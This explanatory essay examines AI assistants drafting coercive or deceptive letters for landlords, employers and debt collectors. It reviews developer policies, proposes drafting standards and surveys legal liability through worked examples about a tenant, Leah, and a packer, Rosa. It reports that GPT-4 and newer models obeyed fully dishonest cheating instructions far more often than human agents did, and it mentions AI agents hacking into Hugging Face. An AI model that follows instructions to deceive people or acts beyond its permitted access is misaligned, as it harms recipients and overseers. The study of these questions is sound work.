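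The comparison with a dial is limited because people normally give an assistant written instructions. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter said they had asked for at least some cheating. Other people who read the instructions judged that 40% had. In the die task, participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In a second task, they had to report income and pay a 35% tax to the Red Cross. They asked human agents to declare 85.0% of the income on average and machines 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

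The agents' behaviour differed much more. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports how often the agents obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human agents obeyed | GPT-4 obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The human agents could earn a bonus for following the instructions, but most stayed honest or cheated less than they were told. Among newer models in the die task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the fully dishonest instructions and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The models may have complied less in the tax task because they had learned that tax evasion is wrong.

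Real employees might obey more often than these participants, who risked only a small bonus. A personnel officer who refuses to write a false warning for her boss could lose her job, a risk an AI assistant doesn't face.

The experiments also had no recipient who depended on the sender. Cheating on the die rolls cost the researchers a few cents, and cheating on the tax reduced a donation to charity. People might ask for less cheating if they had to picture Rosa losing her job, or for more if they were angry with her. All four models are now old, so the compliance rates are out of date.

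The researchers tested warnings that might make the models refuse. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than a ban on the specific act: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's message, but even then it didn't always stop the cheating. Such a ban would be hard to write for letters, because someone would have to foresee each false claim, from an invented late arrival to a wrong notice period. The user also has no reason to add a warning that would keep him from getting what he wants.

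GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to the warnings. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the three newer models more strongly to please users. This would support the approval explanation, but it is a guess, because the experiments didn't compare different ways of training the same model.

### How to test the letters themselves

None of these three studies compares how models respond when the stronger and the weaker party ask for the same letter, or measures the recipient's false beliefs after reading it.

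Researchers could study both questions with pairs of requests about the same dispute. In one, a landlord, Victor, wants to tell his tenant, Leah, that the law lets him keep her whole $1,800 deposit, although she owes him only $600. In the other, Leah wants to tell Victor that the law makes him return all of it. Both claims are false, and the requests would match in length and tone. Other pairs would contain only true claims, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Each model would answer with reasoning switched on, and the user would ask again if it hesitated. Tenants would then read the letters to Leah and landlords the letters to Victor, without seeing the chat, and say how much of the deposit he had to return. The main score would be the share of readers who got this wrong because of the letter, which researchers could estimate by comparing them with similar people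 who had read an accurate letter. They would also count the false claims in the letters to each side. If the letters to tenants contained more, the model would be favouring landlords. If the letters to both sides were equally false but tenants believed them more often, the model would be treating both sides alike but still doing more harm to tenants.

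## What should an assistant do when asked for such a message?

Comparing letters about Leah's deposit would show whether a model favours landlords, but not what it should have written. Companies that build assistants have published rules that partly answer this question but leave most ordinary letters to the model's judgment.

### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of how the company wants its model to behave, distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should only take into account. When Victor asks Claude for a letter to Leah, he is in the first group and she is in the second. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

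Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to anyone it talks to, but this rule covers only what Claude asserts in its own voice. A letter that Victor will sign isn't Claude's statement, so whether Claude may write a false sentence in it depends on the rules on harm. Under those rules, deceptive texts are discouraged, but Claude should weigh the costs against the benefits, considering factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how directly Claude would cause it, and how vulnerable the people involved are.

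Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. By that standard, the threat to sue in the letter for Maya's dentist is worse because an assistant added it without the receptionist asking for it.

The constitution protects users more explicitly than outsiders. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude may not have it deceive users in ways that could really harm them, pressure them with false urgency, or help break consumer protection laws at their expense. If Victor used such a chatbot to collect rent, these protections would cover Leah as a user. If she only receives a letter, her protection depends on Claude's general weighing of harms. The constitution's passages on power mostly concern attempts to dominate a society or an economy, not a landlord's control of one flat.

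Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds the people who use Claude and is more specific. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, the latest changes took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy bans extortion, intimidation, falsified employment records, abusive debt collection and misleading information about laws and procedures. Rosa's manager would break it by backdating her warnings, and Victor would seem to break it by telling Leah she has three days to leave.

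Anthropic's policy has extra requirements for recommendations about evicting a tenant, dismissing a worker or refusing credit: a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the person affected must learn that AI was involved. Users who are only carrying out a decision someone has already made are exempt. The requirements therefore apply if Victor asks Claude whether to evict Leah, but probably not if he has already decided and wants help with the letter. In that case, Leah may never learn that Claude drafted it.

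OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both values could protect Leah. Honesty means that the model is truthful about what it knows and does, which doesn't settle whether it may write Victor's lie for him.

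An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had an example closer to this problem. A user wants a job advert that asks for someone under 30, and the model writes an age-neutral advert and mentions the possible legal issue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

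OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban threats, intimidation and fraud, and forbid automating important decisions about housing, employment or credit without human review. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy has similar rules on fraud and automated decisions. The rules on automated decisions would apply to a company that let a model choose which tenants to evict. The policies offer less guidance when a landlord has made the decision himself and wants help wording the message.

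### Three requests that divide the standards

An assistant could follow at least four standards. It could help with whatever is lawful, refuse to write anything it believes is false or misleading, weigh the harm to the recipient, or take more care as the sender's power over the recipient grows. Three requests based on earlier examples show how these differ:

- **Dues:** Paul wants a letter telling his workers that the union will take $200 a month, and mentions that the real figure is $45.
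- **Old debt:** A collection agency wants to tell Maya that "just $50 today will show good faith", although her debt is too old to sue on.
- **Lateness:** Rosa's manager wants warnings for the days she was late. The dates are correct, but he says he began recording her lateness, and nobody else's, after she complained about unpaid overtime.

### Help with whatever is lawful

The case for this standard is that legislators and courts have already decided what employers, landlords and creditors may do, and that an AI company has no mandate to add its own restrictions. Senders also need help. A landlord with one flat and no lawyer has as much right to send a lawful notice as a company with a legal department, and if the assistant refuses, he may write an unlawful one himself.

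Philosophers who write about coercion give this standard some support. Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by whether the proposal would make the other person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, but it is hard to decide what counts as normal. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies on rights instead, and holds that a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and leaves her no reasonable alternative. "Pay or I'll file a court case" can frighten Leah badly, but Victor has a right to file the case. He has no right to change the locks, so a threat to do that is coercive.

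The standard gives mixed results on the three requests. The assistant would write Paul's false figure, because exaggerating union dues probably doesn't break federal labour law. It would refuse to write the agency's sentence, which probably breaks debt collection law. It should also refuse to write the warnings, since singling Rosa out for complaining is retaliation, but to do so it would have to recognise that accurate warnings can be unlawful.

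The standard also protects people unevenly. The federal ban on empty threats to sue covers a collection agency but not Maya's dentist, though his threat would frighten her just as much. In a state that doesn't ban landlord retaliation, "Withdraw your complaint or I won't renew your lease" may be lawful, though it is wrong to punish a tenant for reporting a broken boiler.

### Never write what the assistant believes is false or misleading

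If an assistant would answer "no" when Victor asked whether he may change the locks, it shouldn't write a letter telling Leah that he may. This test works even if an assistant doesn't have beliefs in the way a person does. To decide whether a sentence is misleading, the assistant could consider how a naive reader would understand it, as US courts do with debt collectors' letters.

Under this standard, the assistant would give Paul a letter with the $45 figure. It would write to Maya only if the letter explained that a small payment could allow a lawsuit for the rest. The warnings to Rosa are harder to judge. Each is accurate, but together they suggest that the manager is enforcing a rule on lateness when he is punishing a complaint. A narrow version of the standard would allow them because each is accurate, but a broader version would not because of what they suggest together.

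Lawyers work under a similar limit, even though clients pay them to take sides. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comments add that a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts. A lawyer for Paul could write a one-sided letter about the union but couldn't include the false $200 figure. An assistant can therefore refuse to write that figure and still be as loyal to Paul as his own lawyer could be.

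One objection is that the assistant hears only one side. It can't know whether Leah paid her April rent in cash, so it can't promise that every sentence is true. But it can take the sender's word on facts that nothing in the conversation contradicts, and write the letter so that the recipient can correct them: "I haven't received April's rent. If you've paid it, please send me the receipt." It has less reason to take Victor's word on the law, which it can look up.

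The standard's main weakness is that the assistant may be wrong. If it mistakenly writes in the letter that Massachusetts gives tenants three days, it hasn't broken the standard. A ban on lying doesn't prevent such mistakes unless the assistant must also check its claims.

### Weigh the harm to the recipient

Weighing harm is the approach closest to what Anthropic asks of Claude. It works well in Maya's case, because the agency would gain $50 while she could face a lawsuit for $2,350. Paul's false figure is less dangerous, since the union can tell workers the true dues before they vote. But Paul has no legitimate interest in workers believing the wrong figure, so even a small harm justifies correcting it.

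However, this standard can give absurd results when applied on its own. Leah may lose her home after an honest eviction notice, while a lie about a late fee may cost her $15. If the assistant counted all harm equally, it would have more reason to refuse the honest notice than the lie. It therefore needs the first two standards to distinguish harm the sender has a right to cause from harm caused by deception, unlawful threats or punishment for a complaint.

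A deal can also be unfair to someone it doesn't harm. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argued that one person can take unfair advantage of another even if both gain. Suppose Victor offers to cancel Leah's debt if she leaves this week. She may be better off than if she still owed the money and lost an eviction case. But Victor may be getting the flat back for so little only because she doesn't know how long an eviction takes.

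Critics of refusals point out that refusing prevents little harm because the sender can download a template instead. This objection is strong for standard letters but weaker when the sender wants something no template contains, such as three backdated warnings that match Rosa's shifts. The manager could write those himself, but he would have to put each lie into words, and in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated much less when they had to do that.

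Anthropic suggests that Claude judge doubtful requests by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. Suppose 1,000 landlords ask for a firm letter about late rent, and 30 of them hope to scare a tenant into leaving without a court case. Refusing would fail the 970 honest landlords, but writing exactly what the other 30 want would mislead their tenants. The assistant can avoid guessing each landlord's motive by writing a firm letter that adds "only a court can order you to leave," which would serve the honest landlords almost as well and be much less useful to the others.

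### Take more care as the power gap grows

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people have special responsibilities towards those who are vulnerable to their choices, and that these responsibilities are stronger the more their actions affect those people's interests. This clearly applies to Victor, who can take Leah to court over her home. It also gives the assistant reason to draft carefully, because it can look up a notice period in seconds, while Leah may have to find a lawyer before a deadline passes.

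The same argument applies to Victor, who also depends on the assistant and could lose months of rent if the notice is defective. Goodin's principle therefore supports checking the letter rather than withholding it.

Lawyers' rules differ on how much a power gap should matter. Under the American model rules, a lawyer who writes to someone without a lawyer must not pretend to be neutral. If that person's interests conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give them is to get a lawyer. In England and Wales, solicitors may not take unfair advantage of anyone, and their regulator has warned them against exploiting an unrepresented opponent's lack of legal knowledge. They also may not mislead others by omission or by going along with a client's deception. In US labour law, the Supreme Court told the National Labor Relations Board to consider workers' dependence on their employer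 when it decides whether the employer's words are a threat.

The assistant would check more in each of the three requests when the recipient could lose more. For Maya, it would look up whether a small payment restarts the time limit in Michigan. For Paul's workers, it would correct the dues and check any claims in the letter about strikes or layoffs. For Rosa, it would ask whether other packers get warnings when they are late. If the manager confirms that he is singling her out, the assistant should decline.

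An assistant can find it hard to tell from a short request which party has more power. A landlord may be a retired woman with a mortgage and one flat, and her tenant may be a lawyer who hasn't paid rent for five months. The tenant is then the stronger party in many ways, and an assistant that always favoured tenants would treat this landlord unfairly.

But the assistant can consider what the recipient could lose by believing a false sentence, and whether she could check it in time, without knowing who is richer or more experienced. The kind of message is often enough to tell. Any eviction letter puts a home at risk, even if a poor landlord sends it to a rich tenant. If the extra care means getting the deadline right, it is almost no trouble for the retired landlord and may save her from having to start again.

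Honest senders may feel insulted if the assistant treats them as suspects. Anthropic lists needless assumptions of bad intent, moralising and excessive warnings among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. The assistant can avoid them by asking what a competent office clerk would ask. For a written warning about lateness, that could be "Which dates was she late?" Asking "Are you retaliating against her?" would accuse the manager, and a dishonest manager would just answer no.

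The assistant should take more care towards the weaker side, but it shouldn't help that side lie either. If Leah asks for a letter claiming that Victor must return her whole deposit even though she owes him $600, the assistant should correct her too. The power gap affects how much the assistant should check, but Leah and Victor both need a true account of the law.

The standards work better together than alone. Law and truth limit what the assistant should write. Harm matters most when the sender's purpose or the effect of an omission is unclear, and the sender's power over the recipient determines how much the assistant should check before handing over the draft. Even together, the standards don't settle every case, because people can still disagree about when an omission misleads.

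### One landlord's request in five versions

On 6 April, Victor still hasn't received Leah's $1,800 rent. He has told the assistant that the flat is in Boston, that she has no fixed-term lease and that this is her first notice in a year. The table shows how the assistant would reply under each standard, assuming it knows the law.

| What Victor asks for | Lawfulness | Truth | Harm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
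| "Remind Leah that April's rent is late." | Write it. | Write it. | Write it. | Write it and invite her to call. |
| "Warn her that I'll go to court if she doesn't pay." He means it. | Write it and mention the notice he must give first. | Write it. | Write it, since he has a right to go to court. | Write it and explain how she can keep the flat. |
| "Say I'll cancel the $1,800 if she's out by Friday. Don't mention that she could stay." | Write it. | Doubtful. Nothing is false, but she may think she has no choice. | Doubtful. She could gain or lose. | Write the offer, but include her other options. |
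| "The law gives her three days to get out. Put that in." | Correct it. | Correct it. | Correct it. | Check the current rule, then correct it. |
| "Say I'll change the locks on Friday. I won't, but it'll scare her." | Decline the threat. | Decline the threat. | Decline the threat. | Decline the threat. |

The reminder needs only a few lines:

> Hi Leah, I haven't received April's rent of $1,800, which was due on the 1st. If you've already sent it, please let me know. If there's a problem, call me this week and we can talk about it. Victor

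For the court warning, Victor also needs the official 14-day notice, preferably on a current form. The assistant can write a letter to go with it:

> Dear Leah, I haven't received April's rent of $1,800. I enclose a 14-day notice. You can keep your tenancy by paying the full amount by 16 April. If you haven't paid, I plan to file an eviction case after 20 April. You would have a chance to put your side to a judge, and only a court can order you to leave. Please call me if you want to discuss a payment plan. Victor

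This letter is firm, and it threatens only what Victor may do. He might object to the sentence about the judge, because it could encourage Leah to stay without paying. The assistant could omit it if he asked, as long as the rest of the letter didn't suggest that she had to leave on 20 April. The official notice and the court papers would still tell her about some of her rights.

The offer to cancel the rent divides the standards most. Landlords and tenants often make such deals, and Leah may welcome one. But Victor has asked the assistant to hide her alternative, and he may be relying on her not knowing about it. A fair draft would let her compare the two:

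> Dear Leah, if you move out and return the keys by Friday, 10 April, I will cancel the $1,800 you owe for April. You don't have to accept. The enclosed notice explains how you can keep your tenancy by paying by 16 April, and I can't make you leave without a court order. The offer doesn't affect your deposit. Victor

If Victor insists on removing the second and third sentences, there is a reasonable argument for writing the offer anyway, since his lawyer in Massachusetts would probably not have to explain Leah's options either. The shorter offer is acceptable if the notice is enclosed, because the notice has to tell her that she can pay and stay. Without the notice, she would have four days to decide whether to give up her home and might not know that she had a choice, so the assistant should keep the two sentences or decline to write the offer.

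In the fourth version, Victor may be repeating something he read about another state. The assistant can tell him that in Boston he has to give 14 days' notice for unpaid rent, and that only a court can make Leah leave. It can then offer the letter with the court warning.

The threat about the locks is false because Victor doesn't mean it, and carrying it out would be a crime. But his aim of getting his rent is legitimate, and the court warning serves it. Suppose he answers, "Fine, just say there'll be consequences on Friday." This is vaguer, but the assistant knows what he wants Leah to fear. It should decline that too and use the actual date when he can file a case.

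### Writing, correcting, asking or declining

Most requests call for a simple draft. If nothing suggests a false claim or an improper purpose, the assistant should write what the sender wants and add no warnings. A barista who was late four times may deserve a written warning, and her manager shouldn't have to justify himself to get one. The drawback is that some dishonest managers will get accurate-looking letters, because the assistant can't tell which managers are dishonest.

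If the sender is mistaken about the law, the assistant should briefly correct them and put the accurate rule in the draft as well as in the chat. It should also say what it changed. If it silently replaced "three days" with "14 days", Victor might think it had made a mistake and change it back. Anthropic also considers it a fault to give users a weaker version of what they asked for without telling them.

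A question is worth asking only if the answer would change the letter. Where the flat is and how the employer has treated other late packers both would. The assistant can often provide a draft along with the question, marking the gap for the answer, so that an honest sender doesn't have to wait. If the sender lies in reply, Anthropic would place at least part of the responsibility on him, and the assistant has acted reasonably on what it knew.

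Leaving out one sentence works when the rest of the letter has a lawful purpose. Victor gets a demand for his rent without the threat about the locks, and Paul gets his argument against the union with the dues stated correctly. This helps the recipient more than a complete refusal would, because a sender with a usable letter has less reason to write his own. The assistant should say plainly which sentence it left out, and it can usually explain why in a line, for example that changing the locks without a court order is a crime.

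The assistant should decline the whole request when the false or unlawful part is the point of it. For example, it should not write a February warning that Rosa's manager invents in March, or a text telling Marta to drop her wage claim or face a call to ICE, because neither message has an honest and lawful version. It can still offer help with a different task, such as a reply to Marta's claim that sets out the hotel's record of her hours. It should also decline when a sender understands a correction and still wants the false statement, as Nadia's manager might after learning that she is due overtime.

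A sender can avoid a refusal by starting a new conversation and leaving out the incriminating detail. Victor could ask for "a final warning about unpaid rent" and say nothing about frightening Leah. The assistant would have no reason to suspect him and should write the letter. If its usual draft for that request gives the right date and states that only a court can order her to leave, Leah still gets an accurate letter, unless Victor changes it before sending it.

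## Who is legally responsible for a message that an assistant drafted?

If Victor, a landlord, sends his tenant Leah a letter telling her to leave in three days, he is legally responsible for it whether he wrote it himself, copied a template or had an assistant draft it. When a manager writes to a worker on a company's behalf, the company is normally responsible. Leah can't sue the AI model, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The only other possible defendant is the company that made the assistant or sold a tool built on it.

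### "The AI told me so"

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and awarded him about C$812.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer who had cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT said he hadn't known it could make them up. The judge still fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them. In the Krafton case, the chief executive had followed much of a plan that ChatGPT wrote, and Dhanawade and colleagues say the judge treated its recommendations as evidence of Krafton's intentions.

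None of these three cases involved a letter to a worker, tenant or debtor. The effect of an honest mistake in such a letter depends on the legal claim, regardless of what caused the mistake.

| Message | What an honest mistake changes |
|---|---|
| Victor's notice gives Leah too few days | Usually nothing. The notice is defective even if he believed it. |
| Nadia's manager tells her she gets no overtime | The shop still owes the overtime, but it may avoid paying double. |
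| A collection agency misunderstands the federal debt collection act | Nothing, if the mistake is about what the act requires. |
| Marta's manager threatens to call ICE unless she drops her claim | Very little, since he can hardly make this threat by accident. |

The Supreme Court set the rule for collection agencies in *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), where a law firm had wrongly told a homeowner that she could dispute a debt only in writing. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act excuses some genuine errors, but the Court held that this defence doesn't cover mistakes about the act itself. It left open whether the defence covers mistakes about other laws, such as Michigan's time limit for suing Maya.

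To avoid paying Nadia double, the shop would need reasonable grounds for thinking it had obeyed the law. An assistant's answer would be weak support if the manager had typed only "She's salaried", and somewhat stronger if he had described her duties accurately and checked the rule the assistant cited. An employer that relied in good faith on a written ruling from the head of the Labor Department's wage division has a complete defence, but an assistant can't issue such a ruling.

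### When the other side can get the chat

US courts generally treat AI prompts and replies like emails, according to *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten. Each side in a federal lawsuit can demand relevant documents that the other controls. If Rosa's manager can log in and export his chat history, he probably controls it.

He also has to keep relevant chats once he can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If he deletes them to keep them from Rosa, the judge can tell the jury to assume they would have hurt his case.

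He might try to withhold the chats under one of two legal protections. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice. The *work product* doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff rejected claims of attorney-client privilege and work product protection for a former executive's chats with Claude. Heppner, who was accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the chats. Rakoff held that privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass chats to others, including government authorities. The work product claim failed because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, not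 at his lawyers' request.

Other judges have protected such chats. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes two employment cases, and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) adds two state court rulings.

| 2026 ruling | Who used the assistant | Did the court protect the chats? |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | A criminal defendant, without being asked to by his lawyers | No |
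| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan | A worker suing without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado | A worker suing without a lawyer | Yes, but he had to name the AI tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, state court, Texas | A principal of a company that was suing | Yes, but the company had to disclose the documents it had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, state court, New York | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |

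The judges disagree about whether telling an AI model something counts as telling an outsider. Rakoff thought Heppner had shared his ideas with an outsider. The judge in *Warner* called AI programs "tools, not persons", and held that the worker would lose work product protection only if she revealed the material to her opponent or in a way that made her opponent likely to get it. The judge in *Morgan* also pointed out that the federal rule for civil cases protects a party's own preparation, not just a lawyer's. All five rulings came from trial courts, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

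The rulings that protect chats concern people preparing for a lawsuit. A manager who asks for a warning letter is usually doing ordinary business, and Katten expects courts to give no protection when non-lawyers use AI for business and don't foresee a lawsuit. If Rosa sues and he then asks ChatGPT how to defend the company, some courts would probably protect that chat. Sidley explains that Krafton's chats became evidence because the advice hadn't come through a lawyer.

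Katten advises companies to have lawyers direct any use of AI connected with a lawsuit, so the most revealing chats may increasingly come from small employers and landlords who never got such advice. But a lawyer's involvement doesn't hide the underlying facts. Rosa's lawyer could still ask the manager under oath when he began recording her lateness.

### Why one prompt can decide a case

Workers usually have to prove retaliation from timing, comparisons with colleagues and the employer's changing explanations. Here the manager stated the motive in the request: "Rosa reported us to the labour department and I want her out this month." In *Trans World Airlines v. Thurston* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a worker with direct evidence of discrimination doesn't need the three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas*, and courts generally take the same approach to retaliation.

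The chat would also have a date. If the manager asked for February's warnings on 6 March, he would find it very hard to claim that he wrote them in February. And if the assistant had replied that backdating warnings was unlawful and he did it anyway, he could hardly say he didn't know.

A worker won't always win just because the manager's prompt was hostile. Suppose the manager with the honest record had typed, "She's reported us and I'm sick of her, but what do we normally do after a fourth late arrival?" Rosa could use the first half of that sentence against him, but he could point to the two warnings he gave her before she complained and his record of dismissing other packers for repeated lateness.

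Workers' chats with an assistant can also hurt them. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* gives the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT for a "playbook" to pursue a discrimination claim against her manager. The employer could present this as proof that she was inventing the claim, though a worker with a real claim might easily ask the same thing.

### Suing the company behind the assistant

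A developer such as OpenAI can pay far more than Victor can, but Leah would be suing over a letter that the developer supplied to somebody else. In a similar case, a US insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process through documents that ChatGPT wrote for one of the insurer's opponents (Nippon Life, 2026).

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and gave up her right to sue again. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) summarises what Nippon alleges happened next. A year after the settlement, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. She showed ChatGPT his messages and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and its answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write at least 44 court filings, one of which cited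 an invented case.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's suit, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practise law (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). The suit was still pending in October 2026, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026).

Leah could consider three routes against a developer:

- **Product liability.** Makers can owe compensation for harm from a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), though, a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a book as a product, after two readers relied on a guide to wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A court might see an AI system differently. Even then, product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, while a false letter usually costs the recipient money, a job or a home. The developer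 would also argue that Victor caused the harm by sending the letter.
- **Aiding a wrong.** Someone who knowingly gives substantial help to a wrongdoer can share the blame. The obstacle is knowledge, because nobody at the developer normally reads the chat.
- **Unauthorised practice of law.** States forbid people without a licence to practise law, and the audit by Escher and colleagues found that chatbots often give the kind of advice courts reserve for lawyers. But a polite rent reminder isn't legal work, and these laws mainly protect the person who gets the advice. That would be Victor. In many states, only officials or a limited group of people can enforce them.

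Nippon's suit could clarify how courts treat knowledge. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent needed to aid anyone's wrong. According to Kalish, Nippon replies that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon also cites legal scholars at Stanford, who found that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persistence. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the AI wanted the result. In another filing, Nippon cites OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, and Nippon argues that this description contradicts OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT merely predicts text.

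Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit for the licensing claim, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. A ruling on that claim may therefore do little to show how courts would rule under the 1917 law or in other states.

A win for Nippon might make it easier for Leah to sue a developer. It could also hurt tenants and workers, because ChatGPT was helping Dela Torre, the weaker party in her dispute. A developer worried about similar suits might restrict legal help for everyone, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

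Companies that sell specialised letter-writing tools may be easier to hold responsible. A vendor that gives landlords a faulty eviction template knows what they will use it for, and one that sends payment demands for creditors may itself count as a debt collector. Regulators can also act against a vendor for misleading its customers. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which sold automated legal documents as the work of a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that DoNotPay had exaggerated what its service could do for subscribers, so the order did nothing for people who received subscribers' letters.

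A New York bill introduced in March 2026 has the same limit. According to Dhanawade and colleagues, it would bar chatbots from posing as lawyers and let deceived users sue, but Leah wasn't the user.

### New laws on decisions

California's governor signed the best-known recent law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must confirm the decision with other evidence or the data behind the system's output, and the employee must get a separate notice explaining that this happened. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

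The law covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, to assist or replace a person's judgment. If Rosa worked in California and her manager asked ChatGPT whether to dismiss her, its answer might count as a recommendation. If he had already decided to dismiss her and asked ChatGPT only to write the letter, the rules on confirming the decision and notifying her probably wouldn't apply, so she would have no right under this law to learn that ChatGPT wrote it.

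Even where the law applies, a false record could satisfy its requirement for human review. The law lets employers confirm a decision with personnel files and managers' evaluations, and Rosa's file would contain the warnings written to order. A reviewer who didn't know how those warnings were produced could approve the dismissal in good faith. The law sets a penalty of $500 per violation and assigns enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

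The governor had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting to notice requirements for businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*). That version would also have covered contractors and decisions such as hiring and promotion (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

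Another California law, SB 951, does require specific wording. From January 2027, employers that carry out a mass layoff because of automation must include the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" in the official notice. They must also say which tasks they are automating. The rule doesn't apply to a letter dismissing one packer for lateness.

Recent rules on housing and credit also tend to concern decisions. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents among landlords, but it doesn't cover eviction letters. Federal law has long required lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks. A lender can't avoid this requirement by using AI. Maya's dentist isn't refusing her credit, so the rule doesn't govern his payment demand.

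Older laws against false notices, retaliation and deceptive debt collection are still the main limits on what these letters may contain. They apply whether or not the sender used AI, so a recipient doesn't have to prove that an assistant wrote the letter.

### Why suing later is a weak protection

A recipient can't sue over a letter until she knows it was wrong, and the deadline may pass before then. A worker has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the one-year limit for suing under the federal debt collection act normally runs from the violation, not from the day the debtor discovers it.

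Suppose Maya gets the "good faith" letter in November 2026 and sends $50. The company that bought her debt sues her in January 2028 for the remaining $2,350, and she first learns from a lawyer what the payment did. Her time to sue the agency over the letter ran out in November 2027.

The sums can also be too small to deter a sender. If a collection agency sends the same letter to 10,000 people with debts like Maya's and 5% of them pay $50, it collects $25,000 and may be able to file new lawsuits over $1,175,000 of old debt. If four recipients sue and each lawsuit costs the agency $1,000 in damages and $3,000 in lawyer's fees, it pays $16,000. These figures are invented, but so few lawsuits may be realistic because most people with legal problems never see a lawyer.

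A class action on behalf of all 500 who paid would be a greater threat, because they could recover their losses. But the act caps the additional damages for a whole class at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, so an agency worth $1 million would owe at most $10,000 on top of those losses.

California's fixed penalties for immigration threats and the rules that make a losing employer pay the worker's lawyer give people more reason to bring small cases. Large companies with legal departments notice these risks, but a landlord with one flat may never have heard of them and may have no money to pay a judgment.

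Leah might have trouble finding a legal claim to bring. If she moves out because of the three-day letter, Victor will not have changed the locks or taken her to court, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to award damages for a false statement of law. If she wins a year later, she may get some money, but another tenant will probably be living in the flat.
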